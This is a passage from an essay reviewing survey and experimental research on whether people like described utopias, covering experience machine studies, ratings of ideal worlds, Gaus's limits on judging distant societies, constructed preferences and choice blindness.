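| Already in the machine, real life unknown | about 24 students | 46% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | about 24 students | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | about 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | about 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Own life, 2018 version | 140 online workers | 42% |
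| Own life, family and friends already in machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

The answers suggest that people weigh reality, enjoyment and the life they already have against one another. If they cared only about living in reality, nearly everyone already in the machine would have left it, and the prison and Monaco would have made no difference if they cared only about keeping their present lives.

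De Brigard attributed his results to a preference for the status quo. When he told another group that their real life was "not at all like" the life they had known, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith later found 71% in a similar case, using a more varied sample from two countries. But De Brigard's first groups were small. The gap between 50% and 54% represents a difference of one student, and with 24 people, a result of 54% could easily reflect a true figure anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

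Weijers's surveys give a rough idea of how much the status quo alone matters. In an earlier round, he asked some students about Boris, a stranger who had always lived in reality, and others about a Boris who had spent half his life in the machine. In the first case 48% chose the machine (45 of 93), and in the second 60% did (75 of 124), a borderline statistically significant difference. He put the total gap between Nozick's case and the second Boris case at about 40 points, so removing the status quo accounts for less than a third of it. The rest came from asking about a stranger and from wording that cleared up misunderstandings. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as worrying that it would break down.

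The preference may also not be a bias. Smith argued that people who stay where they are may be rationally holding on to things they value, such as particular friends and places. A woman who turns down a better world because her sister isn't there has not made a mistake in reasoning. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that, bias or not, people don't want to lose the experience of their existing relationships. The 2018 results support him, since the share willing to enter a machine rose from 42% to 68% if their family and friends had already done so, even though they would meet only copies.

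Rowland's result shows that most people prefer reality when they give up nothing for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that people could not answer that Boris's two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that when reality requires no sacrifice, anyone who thinks it might matter has a reason to choose it, so 90% can prefer it without caring about it much.

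Philosophers are more opposed to entering the experience machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter and 13% said they would. They may have thought harder about it than students, but they have also read textbooks that treat refusal as the obvious answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found in a 2018 study that philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's across different versions of the story, and that philosophers misread its conditions about as often.

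Some evidence hints that strangeness itself puts people off. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug into an experience machine, though he tested many traits at once and warned that he was "fishing". Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine and 53% an experience pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, but their pill also left people in contact with the real world, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

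More recent work has added more interpretation than data. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias helps explain Nozick's result, along with risk aversion. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that people may have "no settled preference to consult" about wholly new experiences.

This applies only partly to utopias. People in a utopia really write novels and make friends, so a reader who refuses the machine because they want real experiences has no similar reason to refuse utopia. A reader who refuses the machine because they would lose their family and home has a good reason not to move to a utopia, but that reason disappears if their own town slowly becomes one.

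Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also suggests why a brief description of a strange world may produce a misleading gut feeling. We judge new things quickly by matching them to the nearest thing we have experienced, and we add details from that experience that weren't in the description. This may be why Karnofsky thought of a mental hospital when he read a summary of *Walden Two*.

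### How far can we see?

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American political philosopher Gerald Gaus gave a reason, unrelated to bias, to be cautious about societies very different from our own. He argued that we can hardly judge how just they would be, though we can judge societies much like ours fairly well. Such judgements require predicting how a society's laws, customs and economy would work together, and our evidence for those predictions comes from societies we have seen. Gaus called the range in which our judgements are reliable our "neighbourhood".

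Errors add up quickly when we judge an unfamiliar society. If we can predict the effect of one reform correctly 90% of the time, and our errors are independent, we have only a 12% chance of being right about all of twenty reforms. The errors aren't independent, because institutions affect one another, and this may make matters worse. For example, a four-hour working day might be delightful in a town with good theatres and miserable in one without.

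Gaus compared possible societies to a mountain range, with height standing for justice. Crooked Timber's *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) sums up his advice as climbing whichever mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one and couldn't reach it if you did. It adds that Gaus didn't believe there was a single highest mountain.

A simple model shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose a society has ten institutions, each of which can take two forms, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible societies. If each institution does good or harm independently of the others, people can improve them one at a time and will always reach the best society. Now suppose the institutions are so entangled that changing any one of them gives a completely unpredictable result. Each society then has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten societies that differ from it in one institution.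 There are therefore about 93 societies that no single change would improve, and people who improve one institution at a time will probably get stuck in one that is far from the best. To reach a better one, they would first have to make their society worse, without being able to see where the changes would lead.

This also weakens the reversal test a little. A society picked at random would be at a peak only 1 time in 11, so Bostrom and Ord are right to ask for an explanation. But a society that has spent centuries fixing one thing after another is much more likely to be at a peak, and its members could be right that every small change they can think of would make things worse.

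Gaus concluded that a free society should give up on a shared ideal, and hoped for an "Open Society" that "forsakes a collective ideal of justice" (quoted in Neufeld and Watson, *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*). Many philosophers have some sympathy with his caution. In the PhilPapers survey, 58% of those who answered a question on method favoured political philosophy that starts from the imperfect world, and 32% favoured starting from the ideal. But Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, observes that the picture of a mountain range has deeply shaped this debate. That picture can make the choice look starker than it is, because real reforms often make life better now and also bring a distant goal closer, as free schools did for people who dreamed of a classless society.

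If Gaus is right, it is reasonable to refuse to move to a utopia, or to vote for one. Karnofsky's complaint that utopias are alien because they are "too many steps away" then seems sensible. But people who can't judge a distant society well should be unsure about it, and many readers are sure they would hate it. Their certainty needs another explanation. They might have noticed an obvious defect, like slavery in More's *Utopia*, or mistaken strangeness for badness. Gaus's argument also gives the utopia's author reason to be unsure, since the author can judge a distant society no better than the reader can.

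People can come to accept an unfamiliar arrangement by trying it. Most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city before it was tested in 2006, but after living with it for seven months, they narrowly voted to keep it. Experience can also confirm a dislike. For much of the twentieth century, children on most Israeli kibbutzim slept in communal houses rather than with their parents, much as they do in *Walden Two*. The children who grew up this way found it normal, but many wanted something different when they became parents, and by the end of the 1990s nearly every kibbutz had moved its children back home.

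## What do people say when asked to rate or imagine ideal worlds?

Parents who had grown up in a kibbutz children's house could judge it from experience, but nobody has grown up in a utopia. Researchers instead describe one in a paragraph and ask people to rate it, or ask people to imagine their own. People find most of these worlds mildly appealing at best, and they disagree a great deal about which ones they like.

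There is little research on how people rate or imagine ideal worlds. When Karnofsky looked for some, the only relevant academic field he found was utopian studies, which has its roots in literary criticism. He attended the field's annual conference in the United States, where people seemed to think that polling the public about utopias was "pretty goofy", and he admits they may have been right.

### Why parts score better than wholes

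None of the utopias in Karnofsky's survey reached an average rating of 4 out of 5, although he had picked the ones he found most appealing in existing books and added some of his own. He recruited respondents through Positly, an online service for finding survey participants. They rated single features of an ideal world much higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all averaged 4.5 or more.

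Simple arithmetic could explain a gap like this. If a utopia has ten features that each put off 10% of readers, and disliking one feature makes a reader no more or less likely to dislike another, then only about 35% of readers (0.9¹⁰) would accept all ten.

To turn this into ratings, suppose readers give a 5 to anything they accept completely and a 3 to anything that contains something they dislike. Each feature would average 4.8 by itself, but the whole world would average 3.7. I made these numbers up, but they show the same pattern as Karnofsky's results, even though no reader in the example rates the whole world lower than the feature they like least.

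The result depends heavily on how much the objections overlap. If the same 10% of readers disliked every feature, 90% would still accept the whole world. If each feature put off a different tenth of readers, nobody would accept it. Real objections probably overlap partly, since a person who dislikes communal dining halls is more likely than most to dislike communal nurseries.

This arithmetic doesn't explain Karnofsky's own reaction to *Walden Two*, or Bostrom's comparison with plastic surgery, in which one person likes each change but dislikes the final result. A researcher could find out how common this is by asking the same people to rate each feature and then the whole world. If people who approved of all ten features still gave the world a 3, the low rating would come from how the features combine, or from other details that readers imagine.

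The comparison also favors the individual features over the complete utopias. The three features that Karnofsky quotes all remove an evil that nearly everybody condemns. A complete utopia usually has to give people something to do as well, and "everyone plays tennis" might have scored badly even by itself. So the gap in scores may partly reflect that people agree more easily on what to get rid of than on what to do afterwards.

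People may still like a world that averages below 4. On a 5-point scale with a midpoint of 3, an average of 3.8 would mean they liked it fairly well.

### Freedom beats government

In the world that scored best in Karnofsky's survey, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want. Everyone has strong friendships, enjoys their days and feels happy and fulfilled. A world he centered on government "performed horribly". This surprised him because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left.

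These people may have liked the wealth and the friendships more than the freedom. But a shorter description of the same world, which left out happiness, wealth and fulfilment, still came third, so freedom seems to have had some appeal of its own. The other worlds in the top five all had plenty for everybody.

The freedom world also gives readers little to object to. They don't learn what people eat or who looks after the babies, so they can imagine keeping their own lives and having more money. If each added detail puts off a few people, a vague utopia should get a higher rating than a detailed one, even when nobody finds it exciting. Karnofsky suspects that such a world leaves readers unmoved, but an average rating can't show whether it does, because a world that everyone rates 4 has the same average as one that half the readers love and the other half find only tolerable.

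A mostly left-wing sample also leaves out many people who think about ideal societies. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven datasets from the United States and Australia, collected between 2015 and 2023, that measured how often people think about an ideal society and whether they view doing so positively. In the United States, people towards either end of the political spectrum scored somewhat higher than those in the centre. In Australia the left scored higher, but the more recent data looked more like the American pattern. The researchers didn't ask participants to rate particular worlds. A conservative who often imagines an ideal society may be picturing a lost golden age, which is very different from most of the utopias critics complain about.

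### A green city and a city of robots

*Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful comparison of two described utopias. In its two studies, some online workers read a paragraph about a green city, others read one about a science-fiction city, and the rest only described an ordinary day in their own lives.

The green city runs on clean energy and has no pollution. People live alongside plants and animals and care for their habitats, and there is "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". The science-fiction city has immense sources of energy and no material limits. Its robots, computers and appliances fulfil "almost every possible human need and desire", and everyone has access to wealth.

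Participants wrote a few sentences imagining life in their city. They then rated it from 1 to 7 on four statements, including "This is the kind of society that I would love to live in".

| Average rating out of 7 | Green city | Science-fiction city |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, first study (82 readers) | 5.02 | 4.50 |
| Liking, second study (189 readers) | 5.54 | 4.25 |
| Belief that ordinary people can help bring it about, second study | 5.12 | 4.43 |

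The difference in liking could easily have been chance in the first study, but it was large and clear in the second. All four average ratings for liking were above 4, the middle of the scale, so people slightly liked even the city of robots on average. On Karnofsky's scale, a rating of 5.54 out of 7 becomes about 4.03 out of 5, which is higher than any of his utopias scored. The comparison is rough because the worlds, the questions and the people were all different, but it suggests that readers can like a short description of a good society reasonably well.

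Readers disagreed most about the science-fiction city. In the second study its ratings averaged 4.25 with a standard deviation of 1.92, so a typical reader was nearly 2 points from the average. Many must have disliked it, and many others would have been happy to move there.

Neither description mentions how friendly people are, but participants also expected the green city to be warmer, more peaceful and fairer than the science-fiction city, even after the researchers controlled for how much they liked each one. They rated the science-fiction city as less warm than the other participants rated their own ordinary lives. Karnofsky similarly imagined fake smiles in *Walden Two*. Expecting less warmth may be a mistake caused by a thin description, but it could also be a sensible guess. Neighbours borrow ladders and look after each other's children partly because they have to, and people whose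 robots meet every need might see less of one another.

Fernando and colleagues interpret the comparison as one between having enough and having as much as possible. But one city also has animals and the other has robots, and anyone who likes woods more than gadgets would prefer the first regardless of wealth. People may also prefer it because trees are more familiar than household robots. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test two more cities, a green one with unlimited wealth and a robotic one with just enough for everyone.

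The people who described an ordinary day never rated how much they would love to live in their own society, so a useful comparison is missing. If they had given present-day life a 3.5, the city of robots would be a popular improvement, but if they had given it a 5, most readers would apparently be better off in the society they already have.

### Better, but not for me

Most Americans feel hopeful about the technological future but "just don't want to live there," according to Smithsonian magazine's *New Poll Reveals Americans’ Predictions of the Future*. The magazine and the Pew Research Center polled 1,001 Americans by telephone in 2014. Almost 60% said technology would improve life in the future, about twice as many as said it would make life worse. But many were wary of particular inventions, such as driverless cars and lab-grown meat.

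This result is compatible with Karnofsky's, even though people here liked the general idea more than its parts and his respondents did the reverse. Karnofsky's popular parts were outcomes, such as an end to hunger, while the unpopular parts in this poll were methods. Nearly everybody can agree that nobody should starve, but people disagree about specific ways to prevent it, such as feeding people laboratory meat.

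Some respondents may reject a wonderful future because they don't believe in it. A commenter on *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on LessWrong, compared asking about such a future to phoning Americans to ask whether they would like to save 50% on car insurance. Everyone would like to if they thought it was possible, but hardly anyone thinks it is, so most would say an annoyed "no" and hang up. The commenter suggested testing the idea by asking people the insurance question. Another reader agreed that people might suspect a trick, as they would if a genie offered them a wish, but thought this was probably a small factor. That reader's main explanation was that many people get a strong sense of meaning from their work and don't want it to become optional.

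People who suspect a trick doubt the pollster's honesty and might love the world described, while people who would miss being needed at work would object to that world even if they believed every word. A researcher could separate the two groups by asking those who said no what would have to change before they said yes.

### How much of a good thing do people want?

Utopian writers often assume that an ideal society should have as much of every good thing as possible. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested whether other people want that. They first surveyed 2,392 people in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. A second survey covered 27 nations and included 5,650 people after the researchers removed those who failed basic checks.

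Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. For happiness, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Most averages were between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of participants chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness.

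The participants were moderate about lifespan and intelligence too. People in the first survey gave a median answer of 90 years when asked how long they would like to live if they aged normally. When the researchers offered them an imaginary pill of eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29.3% wanted to live forever. People also chose an average IQ of about 123, although they could have written down any number.

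These results could support Orwell's view that happiness needs contrast, if people meant their ratings literally. On that reading, a person who chose 75 on the happiness scale asked for some sadness. But nearly two thirds of people also chose to be somewhat unhealthy, and it's hard to believe that so many wanted an illness. Some of them probably treated 80 as a good mark and didn't consider what the missing 20 points would mean.

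The researchers discuss a narrower version of this objection. They had predicted that people would choose less in cultures influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, which treat good and bad experiences as bound up with each other and always changing. The results fitted, with average ideals for oneself of about 74 in those cultures and 80 elsewhere in the first survey, and 72 and 78 in the second. However, earlier research had found that people in collectivist countries, where the group matters more relative to the individual, tend to avoid the ends of any scale. Hornsey and colleagues gave three reasons to think that this habit didn't explain the difference:

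- People wrote in their own numbers for lifespan and IQ, with no scale to avoid the ends of, and the same difference appeared, though for IQ it was weak in the second survey.
- Indonesia and the Philippines are collectivist Asian countries without a dominant influence from those traditions, and their people chose some of the highest ideals of all.
- The two groups of cultures hardly differed in their ideals for society, but a general habit of avoiding the ends should have affected those answers as well.

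These replies answer the objection about cultural differences well, but they do less to explain why the average ideals for oneself fell well short of 100 in every country. If people everywhere treat 80 as a good mark, the differences between countries could be real and the overall level could still be misleading. The answers about lifespan are the best evidence that the moderation is real, but the pill kept only the person answering young. Someone who chose 120 may have feared outliving their family, just as people were more willing to enter an experience machine when their families had already done so.

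The questions about society covered friendliness, morality, equality of opportunity, ambition, crime, freedom, creativity, technology and national security. Answers averaged about 72 in the first survey. The top score of 100 often described something odd to want, such as "absolute friendliness in all things" or absolute ambition in all things, and living in a country full of such people would be exhausting. Some of the goals also conflict, as Berlin would have expected. For example, absolute freedom is hard to combine with absolutely no crime.

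If people really do want about three quarters of most good things, a utopia that offers the maximum of everything could be worse for them than the present. That depends on how they judge lives that differ from their ideal. Suppose someone's happiness is 60 out of 100 and their ideal is 75. If they judge a life by its distance from that ideal, perfect happiness would be worse than their present life, because it is 25 points away instead of 15. But they might be nearly as pleased with 100 as with 75. The researchers asked people only for their favourite level, so we can't tell which is true.

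### What people imagine for themselves

People may dislike a published utopia because of choices its author made, but this is a weaker explanation when they describe their own. Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *What could be?*, analysed the answers of 509 North Americans who had spent a few minutes describing an ideal future in which a cause they supported had succeeded. The cause was reducing economic inequality for 97 of them, dealing with climate change for 216, and either stricter or looser gun laws for the other 196.

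Afterwards, everyone rated how desirable, beneficial, innovative and possible their own imagined future was. The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They had expected to find critics, reformers and escapists, but instead found the following:

- 72% agreed that the future they had described was desirable and would benefit people.
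- 22% were lukewarm, and neither agreed nor disagreed.
- 6%, or about 30 people, disagreed.

More than a quarter of these people therefore failed to describe a future they thought was good, even though they had chosen everything in it and their own side had won. This counts against the idea that readers dislike utopias only because authors describe them badly or have peculiar tastes. But people had only a few minutes to invent a future, and may have rated theirs poorly because they knew they had rushed.

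Some of them may also have described what they expected instead of what they wanted. On a 7-point scale, the 6% averaged only 2.65 for hope about their issue, compared with 4.73 for the majority, and they were much angrier. Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues also found more language of hopelessness in their answers than in the majority's. The lukewarm group used about as much of this language as the 6% did. They didn't use more words to do with risk or threat, as the researchers would have expected if lukewarm people were worried about risks or felt threatened by the change they said they supported. These people seem to have doubted that the good future would come.

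None of them was describing a whole society. A person can imagine that the climate crisis is over without deciding how anyone will work, marry or bring up children, and those details make many utopias sound strange. If 28% of people are unenthusiastic about solving a single problem they care about, we might expect more to be unenthusiastic about a complete new way of life.

People imagine different ideal societies. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) studied the utopias of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most fell into four types, which the researchers call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. These types appeared in all four countries, though some were more common in one country than another.

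Differences in taste could give every utopia a mediocre average rating even if everybody had one they loved. Imagine that the four types are equally popular, and that people give a 5 to their own type and a 3 to each of the others. Every utopia would then average 3.5. A critic who looked only at the averages would conclude that nobody had described an appealing world, even though each world had delighted a quarter of its readers. We should expect this pattern if Morris was right that a utopia expresses its author's temperament. It also suggests that researchers should publish how many people gave each world the top score, as well as the average.

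Some people deliberately leave trouble in the worlds they imagine. In Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?*, a contributor called Ryan says that some of the conflict in an imperfect world makes it better. Ryan wouldn't want scientists and philosophers to have all the answers, because debates are entertaining and competition can give life meaning. Another contributor, Jyotsna, would like politics without personal gain, free or cheaper colleges, and to be friends with Robert Redford. Only a few people could ever have been friends with Redford, however well society was run. Utopian writers also tend to leave out this kind of detail, and it makes Jyotsna's world sound like somewhere a particular person would enjoy living.

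### Would they give the same answer again?

None of these researchers later asked the same people to judge the same world again, so their results can't distinguish firm opinions from answers made up on the spot.

In the invented example, 35% of readers rated the utopia with ten features 5 and the rest rated it 3. Imagine that 1,000 people rate it this week and again next month. If their opinions are firm, the same 350 people will give it a 5 both times. If each person decides afresh, with a 35% chance of giving it a 5, about 350 people will do so next month too, but only about 120 of them will have done so this week. The average is 3.7 both times in either case, so a researcher who looked only at averages would see no difference.

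Hornsey and colleagues came closest to asking twice. Their second survey covered all nine places from the first, but they recruited different people, so the table compares groups, not individuals. The table shows the average of the five ideals for oneself and the median lifespan people chose if they could stay young.

| Place | Ideals for oneself, first survey | Second survey | Lifespan in years, first survey | Second survey |
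|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 79 | 80 | 150 | 150 |
| Chile | 80 | 75 | 127.5 | 150 |
| China | 77 | 79 | 199.5 | 120 |
| Hong Kong | 73 | 70 | 99 | 100 |
| India | 75 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 73 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| Peru | 79 | 75 | 150 | 500 |
| Russia | 76 | 72 | 150 | 150 |
| United States | 81 | 81 | 150 | 250 |

Between the two surveys, the ideals on the 100-point scales changed by no more than 5 points in any place, which would be true whether people held firm opinions or guessed afresh each time. The lifespans people wanted stayed almost the same in five places but changed a great deal in others. The typical Peruvian wanted 150 years in one survey and 500 in the other, while the typical answer in China fell by about 80 years.

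This doesn't have to mean that anybody changed their mind. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, and some write "forever". If nearly half of a country's sample want 150 years or less and almost everyone else wants at least 500, replacing a few respondents can move the median from 150 to 500. It is also possible that people who have never seriously thought about living for centuries have no particular number in mind, and write either 150 or 500 to mean "a lot longer than I expect to get".

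## Do these reactions show that people lack stable preferences over ideal worlds?

A reader's dislike of every described utopia doesn't by itself show that they lack stable preferences, because they may consistently prefer to stay where they are. Contradictory answers give better reason to suspect unstable preferences. Someone who asks for 150 years of life in one survey and 500 in the next, for example, may have no settled view about how long they want to live. People have also contradicted themselves in experiments about bets, politics and clean air, though none of these experiments was about ideal worlds.

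### What would count as a stable preference?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic explains that theories of rational choice assume a person's ranking of options doesn't depend on how the options are described or how the person is asked about them. A stable ranking should also last unless the person changes or learns something new. If Marta prefers a green city to a city of robots, she should still prefer it when the robot city comes first on the page, when she scores each city instead of choosing between them, and when she is asked again a month later.

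Marta can have stable preferences without liking either city. Suppose she scores her present life 6 out of 10 and ten different utopias between 2 and 5. If she would rank them in the same order every time, her preferences are stable. She may be attached to the status quo, or doubt, as Gaus does, that she can judge distant societies, but either attitude could last her whole life.

A person can also have stable preferences and be unable to compare two worlds. Marta might admire the people of Anarres, enjoy the thought of the Culture, and have no idea which she would choose. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people's rankings may be only partial because they have many goals and no common scale to measure them. Marta is consistent if she says "I can't compare them" every time, but not if she puts Anarres first on Monday and the Culture first on Friday without having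 learned anything about either.

That last condition is difficult to check, because a new description of a world usually does tell the reader something.

### One text fits many worlds

A page of prose can't specify a whole society, so readers have to guess the rest. A simple model treats a reader's score as an average over all the worlds that would fit the text:

score = sum of (how likely each world seems, given the text) × (how much the reader values it)

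Suppose a text says that nobody has to work, and a reader can picture only two worlds that fit. In one, people lie about and wait for dinner, and the reader would rate it 3 out of 10. In the other, people build boats and put on plays, and the reader would rate it 9. If the reader thinks the idle world is 70% likely, their expected rating is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8.

Now the author adds one sentence: "The boatyard has a two-year waiting list for apprentices." The reader decides that the idle world is only 20% likely, and the score rises by 3 points to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8, although the reader values idleness and boatbuilding the same as before.

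The sentence shifts the odds in favour of the busy world from 3 to 7 up to 4 to 1. For a reader who follows the rules of probability, it must therefore be about nine times as likely to appear in an account of the busy world as in an account of the idle one. A mention of a waiting list at the boatyard might be that informative, but "Everyone is deeply fulfilled" would not be, because an author could easily write it about either world. This may be why assurances of happiness do so little to make a utopia appealing.

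The model also allows two people with the same values to disagree about a story. Karnofsky recommends *Chaser 6*, a story by Alicorn in which everyone is a digital person who can make copies of themselves. People often fix a copy in a mood that suits a particular job, such as gardening or studying, and all the copies share their memories. Karnofsky expects the story to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others. These readers may want different things, or they may just imagine the copies' lives differently, with some picturing a contented gardener and others a prisoner.

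The model can explain too much, because someone can attribute any change in a rating to the reader having imagined a different world. It makes definite predictions only if researchers ask readers what they are imagining. For instance, a reader who thinks the two worlds equally likely should give the text a 6, and a score of 4 would need some other explanation. The order of the sentences also shouldn't matter much once someone has read them all. If the same ten sentences get a much higher score when the boats come first, the reader is probably not just averaging over possible worlds.

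### Preferences made during the questioning

Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences while answering the question. He begins with an old joke about three baseball umpires, and compares these preferences to the third umpire's pitches. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

His best-known evidence comes from bets. In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein went to a Las Vegas casino and offered people pairs like this, with chips worth 25 cents each:

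| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Risky | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

When people chose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% set a higher price on the risky one. Slovic argues that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets give the odds more weight.

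People who answer this way can lose money. Suppose a woman thinks the risky bet is worth $3 and the safe one $2, but would rather have the safe one. An experimenter can sell her the risky bet for $3, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $2. She has lost a dollar without playing either bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to discredit the finding and designed an experiment to deal with 13 possible objections, but their subjects still gave inconsistent answers.

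In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. Of these people, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this, because choosing clean air is easier to justify but a computer is easier to price. Slovic says that valuing a change in the environment is a complex, unfamiliar task, and that we shouldn't expect people to have stable preferences about it. Valuing an entire society is even more complex and less familiar. People might well choose the more just of two utopias, since justice is a good reason to give, and then give the more comfortable one a higher score.

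However, people stopped contradicting themselves about bets when researchers put them in markets where they made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. The practice may have helped them discover preferences they already had, or it may have given them new ones. Either way, readers of utopias get no such practice, because they never live in the worlds they choose.

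People may also judge utopias inconsistently even when their values are stable. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out particular preferences from more basic values. A reader who has always hated cruelty and loved music might still be unsure how those values apply to a community with a 700-voice choir and a ban on complaining.

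Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences to suit the decision in front of them. But the return to earlier levels suggests that these people also had some preference before the decision.

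### Defending the opposite opinion

People sometimes argue for the opposite of a view they have just expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to test this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and gave them a clipboard with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated topics from the news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale.

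Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing different statements underneath. Two of these now had the opposite meaning, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", but the ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, including the two reversed ones.

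People corrected 47% of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the recorded explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier opinion at least once. The average missed reversal moved the answer by 4.4 points on the 9-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

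Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by asking people to choose between photographs on a computer and then showing them the wrong one as their choice. The 41 participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time but could pick out 84% of them afterwards. Many had thought that they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. With pictures of faces, which are harder to remember, people could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. The study warns that its results may not fully apply to tricks done on paper. Hall and colleagues had also shown people how the trick worked, and counted anyone who then said they had suspected something as having noticed.

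Trust in the experimenter also affects how often people report swaps. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer fault and had an actor fix it. When he seemed incompetent, 44% of people reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent, though by the last swap the difference was no longer clear. People who accept a reversed answer may simply trust a written record more than their memory, which is usually sensible because written answers rarely change on their own.

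People can accept the reversal without losing their original opinion. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that most people could still reproduce their first ratings, whether or not they had noticed the change. But arguing for a new opinion can make it last. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* found that people's political views were still different a week later, especially if they could explain the false answers at length. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, also found lasting changes. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, similarly succeeded in reversing answers about religion, including whether there is life after death.

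If people can change sides on topics they have read about in the news, they could presumably do so about an imaginary society they first read about five minutes ago. Someone who wrongly believed they had given *Walden Two* a high score yesterday might find good reasons for it today. But the people who call utopias dull or sinister haven't been shown a false record of their opinions. Readers have also made much the same complaints about very different books for well over a century, which would be surprising if they had no relevant values at all. Regular answers don't prove that people had a ranking beforehand, though, since the gamblers in Las Vegas also answered in a regular pattern, and their answers contradicted each other.

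### Is our allegiance to utopia "paper thin"?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people do have firm preferences and that utopia doesn't satisfy them. In *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that our allegiance to ideal worlds is "paper thin" and applies mainly to worlds described in very abstract terms. He argues that people think about distant, abstract things in whatever way makes others think well of them, so they praise peace, justice and fraternity, but that concrete details bring out their real desire to rise above other people. They also like to present their fights as a struggle against injustice. A utopia offers few chances to win and few injustices to fight, so they recoil from it and give the first respectable reason that comes to mind.

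If Hanson is right, readers contradict themselves because they have two sets of motives, not because they lack settled ones. Their desire for status would be very stable, and they would keep rejecting a utopia however carefully someone reworded it, because it would have a real defect from their own selfish point of view.

His evidence is a study of 87,000 people in Britain. After allowing for factors such as age, education and marriage, the researchers found that the rank of a person's income predicted their satisfaction with life, but the income itself didn't. A commenter on Overcoming Bias calculated that moving from 40th to 20th in a group of 200 was associated with only about 1.8% more satisfaction, and concluded that most of people's happiness must come from something else. Another complained that no evidence could count against the theory, because a status-seeker would also deny wanting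 status.

A third commenter offered the simpler explanation that details reveal what people would have to give up for a utopia, and "we rightly recoil". Both theories predict that people will like a vague utopia better than a detailed one, so that preference doesn't tell us which is right. But one reader suggested looking at people who expect to lose contests for status. If Hanson is right, they should be keener on utopia than people who expect to win. Utopias with plenty of rivalry should also be more popular than equally comfortable ones without it, at least among ambitious people.

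### When living there would change the judge

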